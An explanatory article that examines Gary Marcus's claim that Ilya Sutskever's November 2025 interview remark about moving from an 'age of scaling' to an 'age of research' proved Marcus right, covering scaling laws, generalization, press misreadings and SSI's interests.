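# Gary Marcus's claim that Ilya Sutskever's "age of research" remark proved him right about scaling

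## What Sutskever said about scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that artificial intelligence (AI) was moving from an "age of scaling" back to an "age of research" (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). Scaling means improving an AI model by using the same training recipe with more computing power, more data and a larger network. Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that he had been arguing this for years.

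Sutskever became known for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. Elon Musk recruited him to OpenAI at its founding in 2015. He began there as research director, according to Fortune (2024). He left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. By July 2026, SSI had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

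Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University and probably the most persistent public critic of the idea that bigger neural networks will be enough. He has long held that AI needs explicit rules and symbols as well as neural networks.

### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

The argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means changing them until the network does better at its task. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model.

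Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training. The model goes through an enormous collection of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's parameters according to how far off the prediction was. Nobody has to write exercises or mark answers, because the text already contains the correct next token.

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pre-training. As Sutskever explained to Patel, the model gets a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps of thought or action, and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step that led to it. In this simple form of RL, the model learns nothing until it reaches an answer. Someone also has to choose the problems and work out how to score them, which pre-training does not require.

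### The scaling law of 2020

The case for scaling rested on measurements reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, then measured each model's error on text it had not seen. They used cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss fell smoothly as parameters, data or compute grew, as long as the other two were not a bottleneck. The network's depth and width hardly mattered within broad limits.

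For compute, spent in the best proportions, the fitted formula was

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Suppose a laboratory multiplies its compute by 100. The constant cancels out, and the new loss is the old loss times 100^−0.05, or about 0.79. A model with a loss of 3.0 would drop to about 2.38. Another hundredfold increase would bring it to about 1.89, a smaller gain for a hundred times the cost. Cutting the loss in half would take roughly a million times the compute.

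The law itself implies diminishing returns, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out in their discussion. They saw no sign of the trend bending within the range they had tested, but they knew it had to level off somewhere, since no model can predict language perfectly. They roughly guessed that the fit would fail at or before a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) builds a floor into the formula, so that only the loss above the floor shrinks with scale, and cautions that the slope can differ between experimental regimes. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Sutskever for discussions and feedback on drafts, so diminishing returns were hardly new to him in 2025.

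None of this depends on Marcus or Sutskever. People can reasonably dispute whether the trend will continue and how much a lower loss improves a model's abilities. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 5%, on a geometric average, and a loss of 2.38 corresponds to about 9%. The formula doesn't show whether that near-doubling will produce a model that can debug a program or prove a theorem. Kaplan and colleagues left this open. They wanted further work on whether lower loss carried over to useful language tasks, and they suspected that a smooth curve might conceal abrupt changes in ability.

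### The passage on scaling

About nineteen minutes into the interview, Patel asked whether there was a more general way to think about scaling. Sutskever said that machine learning researchers used to tinker until something interesting happened. Then came scaling laws and GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and everybody took the single word "scaling" as their guide to what to do next. They scaled pre-training, a recipe that companies loved because it offered "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". He contrasted this with paying researchers to come up with something, which gives companies no such assurance.

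He then conceded that Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training. He hedged this heavily ("maybe it appears") and attributed it to what people were saying on Twitter. The concession still matters because he made it immediately before claiming that pre-training would at some point run out of data.

The data argument is the firmest part of the passage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation for training compute, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the supply of fresh text stops growing, extra compute has to go into a larger network or repeated passes over the same text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss improves predictably when model size and data grow together, and that returns diminish when one of them stays fixed. Sutskever gave no date for the shortage and did not treat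 it as the end of progress. He thought companies could try a different kind of pre-training, RL, or something else. He then said for the first time that the field was "in some sense" back in the age of research.

Sutskever then called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, though he said both ranges were approximate ("plus or minus"). He has not applied these labels consistently. A year earlier he told the news agency Reuters, in remarks quoted in Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that an age of wonder and discovery had now arrived. He also said in those 2024 remarks that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", so they did not amount to advice to stop scaling.

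In the most quoted part of his answer, Sutskever considered what would happen if companies had 100 times the scale they already had. "It would be different, for sure," he said, but he did not believe that everything would be transformed. The worked example happens to use the same factor, which lowers the error by about a fifth. Sutskever did not appeal to the formula, however, and he was judging abilities, not loss. He offered his view as a belief, without a measurement or an experiment to support it.

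Patel asked Sutskever what a new recipe would look like, given that pre-training had come with something close to a law of physics. Sutskever replied that companies had already changed recipes once, when they moved from scaling pre-training to scaling RL. He had gathered, again from Twitter, that they now used more compute on RL than on pre-training. RL can use a lot of compute because each attempt at a problem is long and the model learns relatively little from it. He was reluctant to call this scaling, and thought it better to ask whether a company was using its compute as productively as it could.

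His example was the value function, a component that estimates partway through a task whether it is going well. A chess player who loses a piece does not need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. With a good value function, a model could abandon a hopeless line of proof and learn from the mistake long before reaching a final answer. Sutskever expected this to make RL more efficient, but added that RL could do the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

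Sutskever said the new age of research would be like the old one, "just with big computers". Later in the conversation, he argued that researchers could show that a good idea worked using modest hardware. AlexNet had needed two graphics processors (GPUs), he said, and no experiment in the 2017 paper introducing the transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs, had used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed, and also accepted that much more compute would help in building the very best system.

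SSI has since acted on that view. In July 2026 it announced a deal with Nvidia that would raise its compute by an order of magnitude. Sutskever explained that the company had research "worthy of scaling up", according to SiliconANGLE.

### Why generalization worried him more

Sutskever told Patel that the most fundamental problem is that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people", a complaint that had little to do with the size of computers. Generalization is how well a model handles cases unlike those it was trained on, and how much it can learn from few examples.

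He had opened the interview with an example many programmers would have recognized. A user asks a coding model to fix a bug. The model apologizes, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, the model apologizes again and brings back the first, and the two can alternate indefinitely. Sutskever could not reconcile this behavior with the same models' high scores on difficult tests. Their economic impact also seemed to him to lag far behind those scores.

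He offered two explanations but wasn't sure of either. One, which he called the more whimsical, was that RL makes models too single-minded. The other was that companies design their RL training with the public tests in mind because they want good results on release day. If models generalize poorly, this training would raise their test scores more than their general competence.

Sutskever illustrated the point with two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The second practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said current models resemble the first student but with even more practice, because their developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. In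 his view, such a model can readily use all the algorithms, but there is no particular reason to expect good judgment from it on an unfamiliar job.

Patel then asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, which exposed a weakness in the analogy. Sutskever could only answer that some people have "it", and that he had known such a student as an undergraduate. Patel suggested that pre-training might be another 10,000 hours of practice that the model gets automatically, in which case it would not be evidence of good generalization either. Sutskever did not settle the point because he found pre-training too hard to reason about.

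Sutskever also compared models with teenagers, who learn to drive in about ten hours and notice their own mistakes without a grader. He granted that evolution may have supplied part of that ability, but doubted that it could explain how people learn mathematics or programming. He believed that some principle of machine learning could close the gap, but declined to describe it.

This is weak evidence. The bug loop is an anecdote about the coding tools of 2025, the two students are hypothetical, and the proposed remedy is secret. The claim that people learn from far fewer examples is much better supported, since models are pre-trained on more text than a person could ever read. But learning inefficiently does not by itself limit what models can do after training on a vast amount of data.

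### Did he say that scaling is over?

The transcript contains neither the words "scaling is over" nor the sentence in the episode's full title, "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research", which is Patel's paraphrase. An online summary of the episode, also called *Ilya Sutskever*, puts "the age of scaling is over" in quotation marks as though Sutskever had said it.

That paraphrase is defensible, because Sutskever used the past tense for the age of scaling and said that the field was back to research. But dropping the words "the age of" changes the claim. An age of scaling can end because companies need new ideas more than larger versions of the old one, even while larger versions keep getting better.

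Press coverage varied in how accurately it reported Sutskever's remarks. Briefly's *OpenAI cofounder says scaling compute is not enough to advance AI* stayed fairly close to the interview and quoted his answer about a hundredfold increase in scale. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) said in its key points that more compute and data no longer guaranteed progress, which is a stronger claim than any he made. When Sutskever clarified on X that he expected continued improvement, The Decoder described him as walking back his comments about "the end of scaling".

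Some of his remarks, however, could support a pessimistic reading. About an hour in, he predicted that current work "will go some distance and then peter out". He immediately added that it would continue to improve but would not be "it", meaning the kind of system that nobody yet knows how to build. Asked when an AI might learn as well as a human being and then become superhuman, he estimated 5 to 20 years. Patel then asked what it would look like if the existing approach "stalls out" after a couple more years. Sutskever repeated the phrase without objecting to it, and said he thought the companies would all end up looking much alike, with "stupendous" revenue and perhaps not much profit.

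## Marcus's case that he was right

Marcus responded to the interview in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste* (2025), a post on his Substack. The interview came out on 25 November 2025 and the post refers to a comment another researcher made on X that day, so he almost certainly published it in the last days of the month. He took Sutskever to be saying that scaling "is flattening out" and that the field needed new techniques. He wrote that none of it should surprise anyone who had followed him, because "essentially all of it" was already in two of his texts.

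Marcus's 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* lists ten concerns about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in the magazine Nautilus in 2022. Marcus attributes four points to Sutskever and says he made them first himself: the returns from scaling diminish, models generalize badly, AI needs more built-in structure, and neural networks need symbolic methods to complement them.

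### Generalization

Sutskever's remarks match Marcus's earlier claims most closely on generalization. Marcus quotes Sutskever's complaint that models generalize far worse than people, which is much the same complaint Marcus made in 2018. His example then was a made-up word, "schmister," defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person who hears that definition knows at once whether they have a schmister, and whether their best friend does. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. He contrasted this with his 1999 experiment, in which seven-month-old infants learned abstract, language-like rules in two minutes. Sutskever makes the same point with the example of a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours.

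Marcus also had a diagnosis, based on experiments he ran in 1997. He trained small, three-layer networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. The networks received each number in binary, with one input node and one output node per digit. He trained them only on even numbers, then tested them on both even and odd numbers. They copied the even numbers they had seen and some new even ones, but failed on all the odd numbers. For example, a network given 15 would answer 14.

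The mistake is easy to understand in binary, where fifteen is 1111 and fourteen is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so the last output node had never been on during training, and the network had learned to leave it off. The training examples fit the rule "copy all the digits except the last, and make that one 0" just as well as "copy the number", the rule a person would probably guess. Marcus reported that adding hidden units or layers did not help. He concluded that these networks could interpolate, or handle new cases lying among their training examples, but could not extrapolate beyond them.

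He thought the much larger networks of the 2010s had the same weakness. A system that had learned the brick-breaking video game Breakout failed when researchers at the AI company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into passages for a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus saw this weakness as the main reason to look beyond deep learning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do, or learn to do, the full range of human intellectual work.

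None of those systems was a modern LLM, and Marcus qualified most of the headings for his ten concerns with "thus far". He was less cautious about common sense. He gave the question of whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin as an example of a problem for which deep learning had little to offer, and any current chatbot can answer it. He had identified a weakness that Sutskever still considered fundamental seven years later, but he underestimated how much neural networks could do despite it.

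### Symbols and built-in structure

Marcus thought the 1997 networks lacked variables, such as an x that can stand for any number. Symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming with explicit rules and logic, is built on variables. His example was f = ma, which gives the force for any mass and acceleration, including values no one has tried before. Neurosymbolic AI combines such rules with neural networks. Marcus accepted that symbolic systems had often proved brittle on their own, so he wanted deep learning to handle perception and symbols to handle inference and abstraction. He did not want to abandon deep learning, which he called a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches.

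By 2022 he had better evidence. At the end of 2021, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep learning entries by three to one in a competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, which Marcus suspected was why memorizing sequences of moves helped so little. He also argued that two of DeepMind's most famous systems were hybrids. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, paired neural networks with a search through possible moves, a symbolic technique from the 1950s. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, combined deep learning with what he described as carefully constructed symbolic representations of molecules.

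Marcus uses "innateness" to mean structure that a system has before it learns anything. In 2018 he complained that researchers deliberately kept such structure to a minimum. One network, for example, had learned from raw pixels to predict how towers of blocks would fall, although its designers could have given it Newton's laws. He suggested looking at what infants may start out with, such as notions of space, time and objects, and ways of representing variables. Deep learning already had one successful example of innate structure in convolution, a wiring pattern that builds in the assumption that an object remains the same when it moves across an image.

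In the November post, Marcus described Sutskever as "open to neurosymbolic techniques, and innateness", and attributed to him the phrase "new inductive constraints". An inductive constraint limits what a learner will conclude from its examples. For instance, a built-in preference for "copy the number" would have let the 1997 networks succeed. Marcus had undoubtedly argued for both neurosymbolic techniques and innateness years before the interview, but it is much less certain that Sutskever was endorsing them.

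### The prediction of 2022

The 2018 paper came two years before Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling laws. Marcus criticized those laws in the Nautilus essay, with two arguments he has repeated ever since. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, a February 2025 commentary for Fortune, Marcus reprinted both arguments and called them central to the Nautilus essay.

One of Marcus's arguments was that the scaling laws measured the wrong thing. Kaplan and colleagues had tracked how well a model predicts words, and Marcus argued that this differs from the deep comprehension true AI would need. To show the difference, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story fluently, but wrote that the person drank the juice and died.

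Marcus's other argument was that the scaling laws, unlike the law of gravity, were "mere observations that might not hold forever". He compared them with Moore's law, a long-running trend in computer chips that had arguably begun to slow about ten years earlier. He then made his prediction: "We may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning ..." As evidence he cited research by DeepMind and others on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had started to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a Google paper that, by his summary, concluded that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

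Marcus hedged that sentence with "may" and "perhaps", and he gave no date, test or amount of compute at which the limit would show. In the November 2025 post, he said the essay had "explicitly argued" that the scaling laws would eventually reach diminishing returns, which is firmer than what he wrote in 2022.

Kaplan and colleagues had also expected diminishing returns in prediction error and an eventual end to the trend. Marcus's more distinctive claim was that models would keep getting better at predicting text without becoming reliable or learning to reason. Of his claims, this is also the closest to Sutskever's doubts about a hundredfold increase in scale.

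Marcus told Leah Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview for the magazine Communications of the ACM, that he coined the phrase in the 2022 essay. But his 2018 paper opens with a quotation from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, who wrote in December 2017 that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech. Marcus was early in applying the idea to LLMs, but it was already in circulation.

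"Essentially all of it" is also too strong. Sutskever's firmest argument was that pre-training will run out of fresh text, and Marcus did not make that argument in either of the two texts. He also did not anticipate Sutskever's suspicion that companies design their reinforcement learning around public tests, although he complained in 2022 that benchmarks were a poor guide to intelligence.

Marcus could have claimed more than he did. In *CONFIRMED*, a November 2024 post, he wrote that everyone was landing in more or less the same place and that price wars would make profits elusive. A year later, Sutskever told Patel that AI companies would probably end up looking much alike, perhaps without much profit. However, Marcus expected revenue to stay low, while Sutskever expected it to be stupendous.

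### Why Sutskever's agreement counts

Marcus had been saying these things for years, so agreement from Sutskever could add credibility that repetition could not. Marcus calls him "an icon of deep learning". Someone in that position has every reason to hope that larger networks will be enough and has seen from the inside what happens when companies build them, so any doubts he has are stronger evidence than those of a long-standing critic.

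This is a reasonable argument, but by November 2025 Sutskever was no longer speaking against his own interest. He was running a company whose appeal to investors depended on its research ideas, so he stood to benefit if ideas had become the bottleneck.

Marcus lists three others who, like Sutskever and himself, "no longer think" that pure scaling could solve the remaining problems: Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; and Chollet. LeCun is the most striking name because he had mocked the 2022 essay, joking that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Chollet is hardly a convert, since he had voiced his doubts in 2017 and commented on a draft of Marcus's 2018 paper.

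Marcus also shares some of the credit. He notes that Subbarao Kambhampati had argued for years that LLMs are limited in planning, and that the linguist Emily Bender had long complained about LLMs "sucking the oxygen from the room" for other research. Sutskever used almost the same words in the interview, telling Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", as The Decoder reported.

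In the same post, Marcus allowed that he could still be wrong. "Of course it ain't over til it's over," he wrote, and pure scaling might "somehow magically" succeed. He defined pure scaling as adding data and compute "without fundamental architectural changes". That definition leaves room to argue about any later success, because if a model improves through a new kind of training, his claim about pure scaling could still hold.

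### The trillion dollars

If Marcus was right, companies spent years and a great deal of money on an approach that was never going to reach AGI. He put the cost at roughly a trillion dollars, much of it for Nvidia chips and very large salaries. He called this a back-of-the-envelope estimate and did not itemize it. Nine months earlier, in Fortune, he had put the figure at about half a trillion.

The order of magnitude is plausible. Marcus quotes Rogé Karma's article in The Atlantic, which cites an estimate that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla would spend $560 billion on AI-related capital investment in 2024 and 2025 and earn $35 billion in AI-related revenue. He also cites the writer Ed Zitron's calculation that large technology companies need $2 trillion in AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending. Marcus thought they could reach that figure only with new ideas.

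Marcus attributed the continued investment to how venture capital funds are paid. They typically charge clients a 2% management fee, which on a billion-dollar fund is $20 million a year whether or not the investments succeed. Scaling gave them large, plausible-sounding projects to fund. If those failed, the clients, including pension funds, would take the loss. He said the worst case could be a banking crisis like that of 2008, though he admitted that nobody knew how far the damage would spread.

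His estimate measures what companies spent, which doesn't show how much they wasted. Marcus wrote only that the trillion had "perhaps" been wasted. The same chips run products that people pay for, and they can train whatever systems come next. This objection doesn't apply to Marcus's argument that other approaches were neglected because very little money went to anything but LLMs.

### A series of vindications

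Marcus had already taken other events as proof that he was right before Sutskever's interview. In *CONFIRMED* he announced that LLMs had "indeed reached a point of diminishing returns", citing two new pieces of evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen had said on a podcast that more graphics processors were no longer bringing matching improvements in intelligence, and the journalist Amir Efrati had written on X that OpenAI's forthcoming Orion model showed progress slowing. Both remarks were second-hand, and neither included a measurement.

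In February 2025 Marcus published *Five ways in which the last 3 months … have vindicated "Deep learning is hitting a wall"*. He said he wrote it on his birthday "because there is no sweeter gift than vindication". He already believed that Sutskever had come around to his view, because of a talk at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. He believed the same of Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who had said that scaling laws were empirical observations like Moore's law, not physical laws.

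In that post, Marcus conceded that there had been "one more huge advance" since the 2022 essay, and said he had been agnostic about how many more there would be. He also admitted that he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work. He still found it prone to inventing facts and making reasoning errors.

One of the five vindications depends on a very loose use of the word "neurosymbolic." The Chinese company DeepSeek had used fixed rules to check some kinds of answers while training its R1 model, and Marcus greeted this with "Neurosymbolic for the win!" But those rules did not give the model itself any of the variables or logic he had asked for in 2018.

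By then companies were also scaling test-time compute, the computation a model does while working on an answer. Marcus saw this as support for his view that LLMs needed new techniques, and he expected test-time compute to help for a while. In Fortune he noted that companies had mostly demonstrated it on mathematics and coding, probably because they could generate huge amounts of verified training data there. He doubted that it would work as well on open-ended, real-world problems. This prediction is more specific than anything in the 2022 essay.

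After NeurIPS in December 2025, Marcus wrote in *'Scale Is All You Need' is dead* that the field was finally coming round, and cited Sutton's keynote as a sign. He dropped the caution he had shown after Sutskever's interview, writing of the hope that scaling LLMs would lead to general intelligence, "I said it would never work. It didn't." He called for neurosymbolic AI, work on causality, and world models, which are internal representations of how things behave. But he also reprinted a May 2022 passage in which he conceded that scaling "may well be better than anything else we currently have".

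## Other readings of what Sutskever meant

Within three days of the interview's release, Sutskever posted a correction on X. He wrote that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He said he had already made this point to Patel but it had not come across.

The Decoder added the post to its article on 28 November 2025 and treated it as a retreat. The interview mostly supports Sutskever, who had told Patel that current work would continue to improve. But he had also said it would "peter out" and gone along with Patel's phrase "stalls out", though he may have been thinking more of the business than the models. A listener could reasonably have concluded that he expected progress to stop, but after the correction that was no longer a fair account of his view.

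Even sympathetic summaries conflated the two ideas. Marketing AI Institute's *A Fundamental Rethinking of How AI Learns* described the era of scaling as "hitting a wall", then in the next sentence quoted the institute's chief executive, Paul Roetzer, who said that for Sutskever scaling "will keep leading to improvements".

Marcus does not mention the correction in his post, which appeared the same week and may have come first. Much of his case is compatible with it, because returns can diminish without stalling, as they do in the 2020 scaling law. Marcus wrote that each bigger model "ekes out measurable improvements". The correction fits less well with his summary of Sutskever as saying that scaling was "flattening out". It also conflicts with his supposition, on behalf of "Sutskever and the rest of us", that LLMs had to some extent run their course. The two men seem to disagree about how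 much improvement is left, and neither gave a figure.

### The Reuters report of 2024

A similar case occurred a year earlier, in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Sutskever had told the agency that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The reporters paraphrased this claim, and the remarks they quoted directly, about an age of wonder and scaling the right thing, did not mention a plateau. The closest he came was saying that everyone was looking for the next thing.

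Readers disagreed about whether Sutskever had really said that scaling had plateaued. Some thought the quotations did not support this, since a person can look for a better method while the old one still works. Others replied that reporters routinely paraphrase to save space, and that a reputable agency is attributing a claim to someone when it writes that the person told it so. The second group was probably right about how journalism works, and Sutskever must have said more than the few sentences Reuters printed. But a paraphrase can easily lose a qualification, and this one left unclear whether he thought the gains from scaling had ended or had only become smaller.

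It was also unclear how much Sutskever could know about whether scaling had plateaued. He had left OpenAI before it trained its first model on about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and one disappointing run at one company would have been weak evidence anyway. To establish a plateau, several laboratories would have had to try much larger runs and fail.

*No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, accepted the plateau but argued that compute could remain as important as before, because companies would use it elsewhere. Pre-training is only one part of developing a model, and the paper described rapid progress in the later stages of training and in techniques that a model uses while it works on an answer. The think tank also hoped that automatic checking of answers might allow a more general kind of self-play, in which a system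 improves by competing with itself, as earlier programs did to surpass people at Go.

A year later, Sutskever told Patel that self-play had attracted him because it needs compute but no data, which would help if data were the ultimate bottleneck. He had come to think its traditional form was too narrow, good for negotiation, conflict and strategy but not much else. He believed related methods still used the idea, such as giving one model an incentive to find mistakes in another's work.

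By then Sutskever had also become less definite about pre-training. If he did tell Reuters that its gains had plateaued, he partly retreated from that claim, before anyone accused him of doing so, when he told Patel that Google seemed to be getting more out of pre-training.

### What evolution built in

Marcus described Sutskever as open to neurosymbolic methods and innateness, and at least the neurosymbolic part is harder to defend. Neither "neurosymbolic" nor "inductive" appears in the interview transcript, and Sutskever never proposes adding rules, logic or symbols to a neural network. Marcus worked partly from a summary of the interview, which he placed at the top of his post, and the phrase "new inductive constraints" may have come from there.

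One of Sutskever's answers suggests that he had not come round to Marcus's view. Patel raised a difficulty with value functions that DeepSeek had described in its paper on R1. A model can take so many routes through a problem that it may struggle to learn which halfway points are promising, especially in coding, where it might pursue a wrong idea, go back and change something. Sutskever replied that this sounded like a "lack of faith in deep learning". He said it might be difficult, but there was "nothing deep learning can't do". He was talking about a single component and may have been half joking, so this is hardly a considered position on the limits of neural networks.

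Sutskever's account of how he chooses research ideas fits with that answer. He looks for simple principles drawn from the brain, such as the artificial neuron, the idea that a network should learn from experience, and distributed representation, which spreads each concept across many neurons. These are founding ideas of the neural-network tradition, and Marcus complains that researchers have relied too exclusively on that tradition.

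Marcus has a stronger case on innateness. Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost the ability to feel emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man stayed articulate and could still solve small puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thought the case might show that emotions shape the human value function in some important way that evolution has hardcoded. He also felt strongly that evolution had built in social desires, such as wanting other people's good opinion, although he could not explain how. It is hard to see how genes could specify social standing as a goal, because the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information, whereas it can detect the chemical behind a smell directly.

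Sutskever considered the explanation that evolution marks a fixed location in the brain and makes people care about whatever activates it. He rejected it because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

Emotions and social desires, however, concern what people want, while Marcus's 2018 proposals were mostly about what people know before they learn anything. Sutskever partly agreed about innate knowledge, because he thought evolution had probably given people a great deal of help with vision, hearing and movement. He believed that as a five-year-old excited about cars, he could already recognize them well enough to drive, even though a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety.

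Sutskever doubted that evolution explains why people are good at mathematics and programming, because both skills are recent. If a skill was useful to our ancestors for millions of years, people may be good at it because evolution supplied a prior, meaning built-in knowledge or expectations. Since people also learn recent skills well, he inferred that they "might have just better machine learning, period". Whatever makes them good at learning is then probably a fundamental principle rather than a complicated prior.

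One weakness in the inference is that people may learn recent subjects by reusing ancient abilities. A student of geometry, for example, may draw on the same sense of space that an ancestor used to find the way home. Sutskever at first included language alongside mathematics and coding, then put more weight on the other two, which was sensible because linguists have argued for decades about how much of language is innate.

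Marcus could also reply that a better way of learning is itself a kind of innate structure. The built-in variables he proposed in 2018 would be as useful in algebra as in programming. Sutskever has kept his principle secret, so nobody outside SSI can rule out that it resembles what Marcus had in mind. But nothing in the interview suggests that it does. On the available evidence, Sutskever wants a better general learner and expects to get one within deep learning.

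Sutskever mentioned the possible obstacle that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, part of the human advantage would come from computing power, and closing the gap might require bigger machines as well as a better idea. Neither Marcus nor the press coverage gave this caveat much attention, although it bears directly on whether scale matters.

### SSI's interest in an age of research

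A more cynical reading is that Sutskever, who has a financial interest in research ideas, was promoting his company. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, far less than its largest competitors, and he told Patel that it differed mainly in its technical approach. Asked how it would make money, he said that it was focusing on research for now and that the answer would reveal itself.

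Patel also asked how SSI could test its ideas without the compute that other leading laboratories have. Sutskever argued that SSI was less outmatched than it looked, because its competitors use much of their compute to serve customers and many of their people work on products. Patel answered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, excluding the cost of running its models for users. That was more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said the larger companies had to divide their research among many projects and kinds of data, whereas SSI could concentrate. He gave no figures for SSI's research compute, so readers cannot check his side of the comparison.

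His earlier statements give this reading some support. Patel first interviewed him in March 2023, when Sutskever was still chief scientist at OpenAI, and titled one part of the interview "New ideas are overrated". Patel's headings can be blunter than what his guests say, but this one is very different from "we are back to the age of research". In the same interview, Sutskever said he did not expect LLMs to turn out to have little economic value, but that if they did, the likely reason would be poor reliability.

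A month later he was already predicting that scaling would slow down. In remarks that STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship program, published as *The Future of Deep Learning* (2024), he explained that companies had been able to scale quickly by reassigning machines in data centers they already owned to a single training run. Once training runs filled that capacity, companies would have to build new data centers, which takes time. He expected progress to remain robust because researchers would find improvements in many other layers of deep learning.

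So Sutskever was already interested in other sources of progress before he left OpenAI. But in 2023 he was describing a delay in construction, and he did not suggest that a model with a hundred times the compute would disappoint. His public doubts about what more scale would achieve came after he founded SSI. That timing is what one would expect from a salesman, but also from a researcher who changed his mind as the results came in, or who felt freer to speak once he had left a company committed to scaling.

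Sutskever's conflict of interest is a good reason to give his authority less weight, but some of his claims depend on that authority more than others. Anyone can check whether models need more examples than people do, or estimate how much text remains for pre-training. His belief about a hundredfold increase in scale rests largely on his own judgment, and his claim to have a promising principle rests on it entirely. Executives who have committed enormous sums to data centers have an equally obvious interest in saying that scaling works, so Sutskever's motives are no reason to believe them instead.

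If Sutskever had only wanted to attract investors, he would not have volunteered that his competitors could earn "stupendous" revenue, or insisted on X that their method would not stall. He also turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI, which came while he was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. One of his cofounders, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta. Refusing the offer suggests that Sutskever believes in his ideas, though they could still be wrong.

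Sutskever told Patel that a researcher needs a "top-down belief" about how things must work, to keep going when experiments contradict it. This is reasonable, because a bug can make an experiment fail even when the idea is correct. But he could also stay confident despite a good deal of evidence that he is wrong.

### Doubtful about LLMs, confident about AGI

Sutskever can doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI and still expect AGI fairly soon. Patel described this position to him in the interview, suggesting that the existing companies would keep earning revenue from their approach without reaching a system that learns like a human, until perhaps one laboratory found the right method. Sutskever did not dispute that account. He added that competitors would learn from a breakthrough that something different was possible, though not how to copy it, and would start trying to work out what it was.

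Sutskever's complaint about the term AGI helps explain the missing ingredient. He told Patel that the term caught on as a reaction to narrow AI, such as chess programs that could beat a world champion and do nothing else. Pre-training then seemed to produce the opposite of narrow AI, since more of it made a model better at nearly everything. He thought the term and pre-training together led people to imagine a finished system that could already do every job. By that standard "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack most of the knowledge they would need and learn it as they go.

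Sutskever would rather build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Companies would put copies of it to work, and the copies would become competent through trial and error. He thought very rapid economic growth could follow, though he found the speed hard to predict because so much of the world moves slowly.

This is a much more optimistic picture than Marcus's post conveys. Marcus wrote that Sutskever was "clearly not forecasting a bright future for pure large language models". That is fair if a bright future means reaching AGI, but not if it means improving and selling very well. Both men think larger LLMs alone will fall short of the final goal, but they disagree about what should come next. Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years implies that he thinks the remaining problem can be solved fairly soon.

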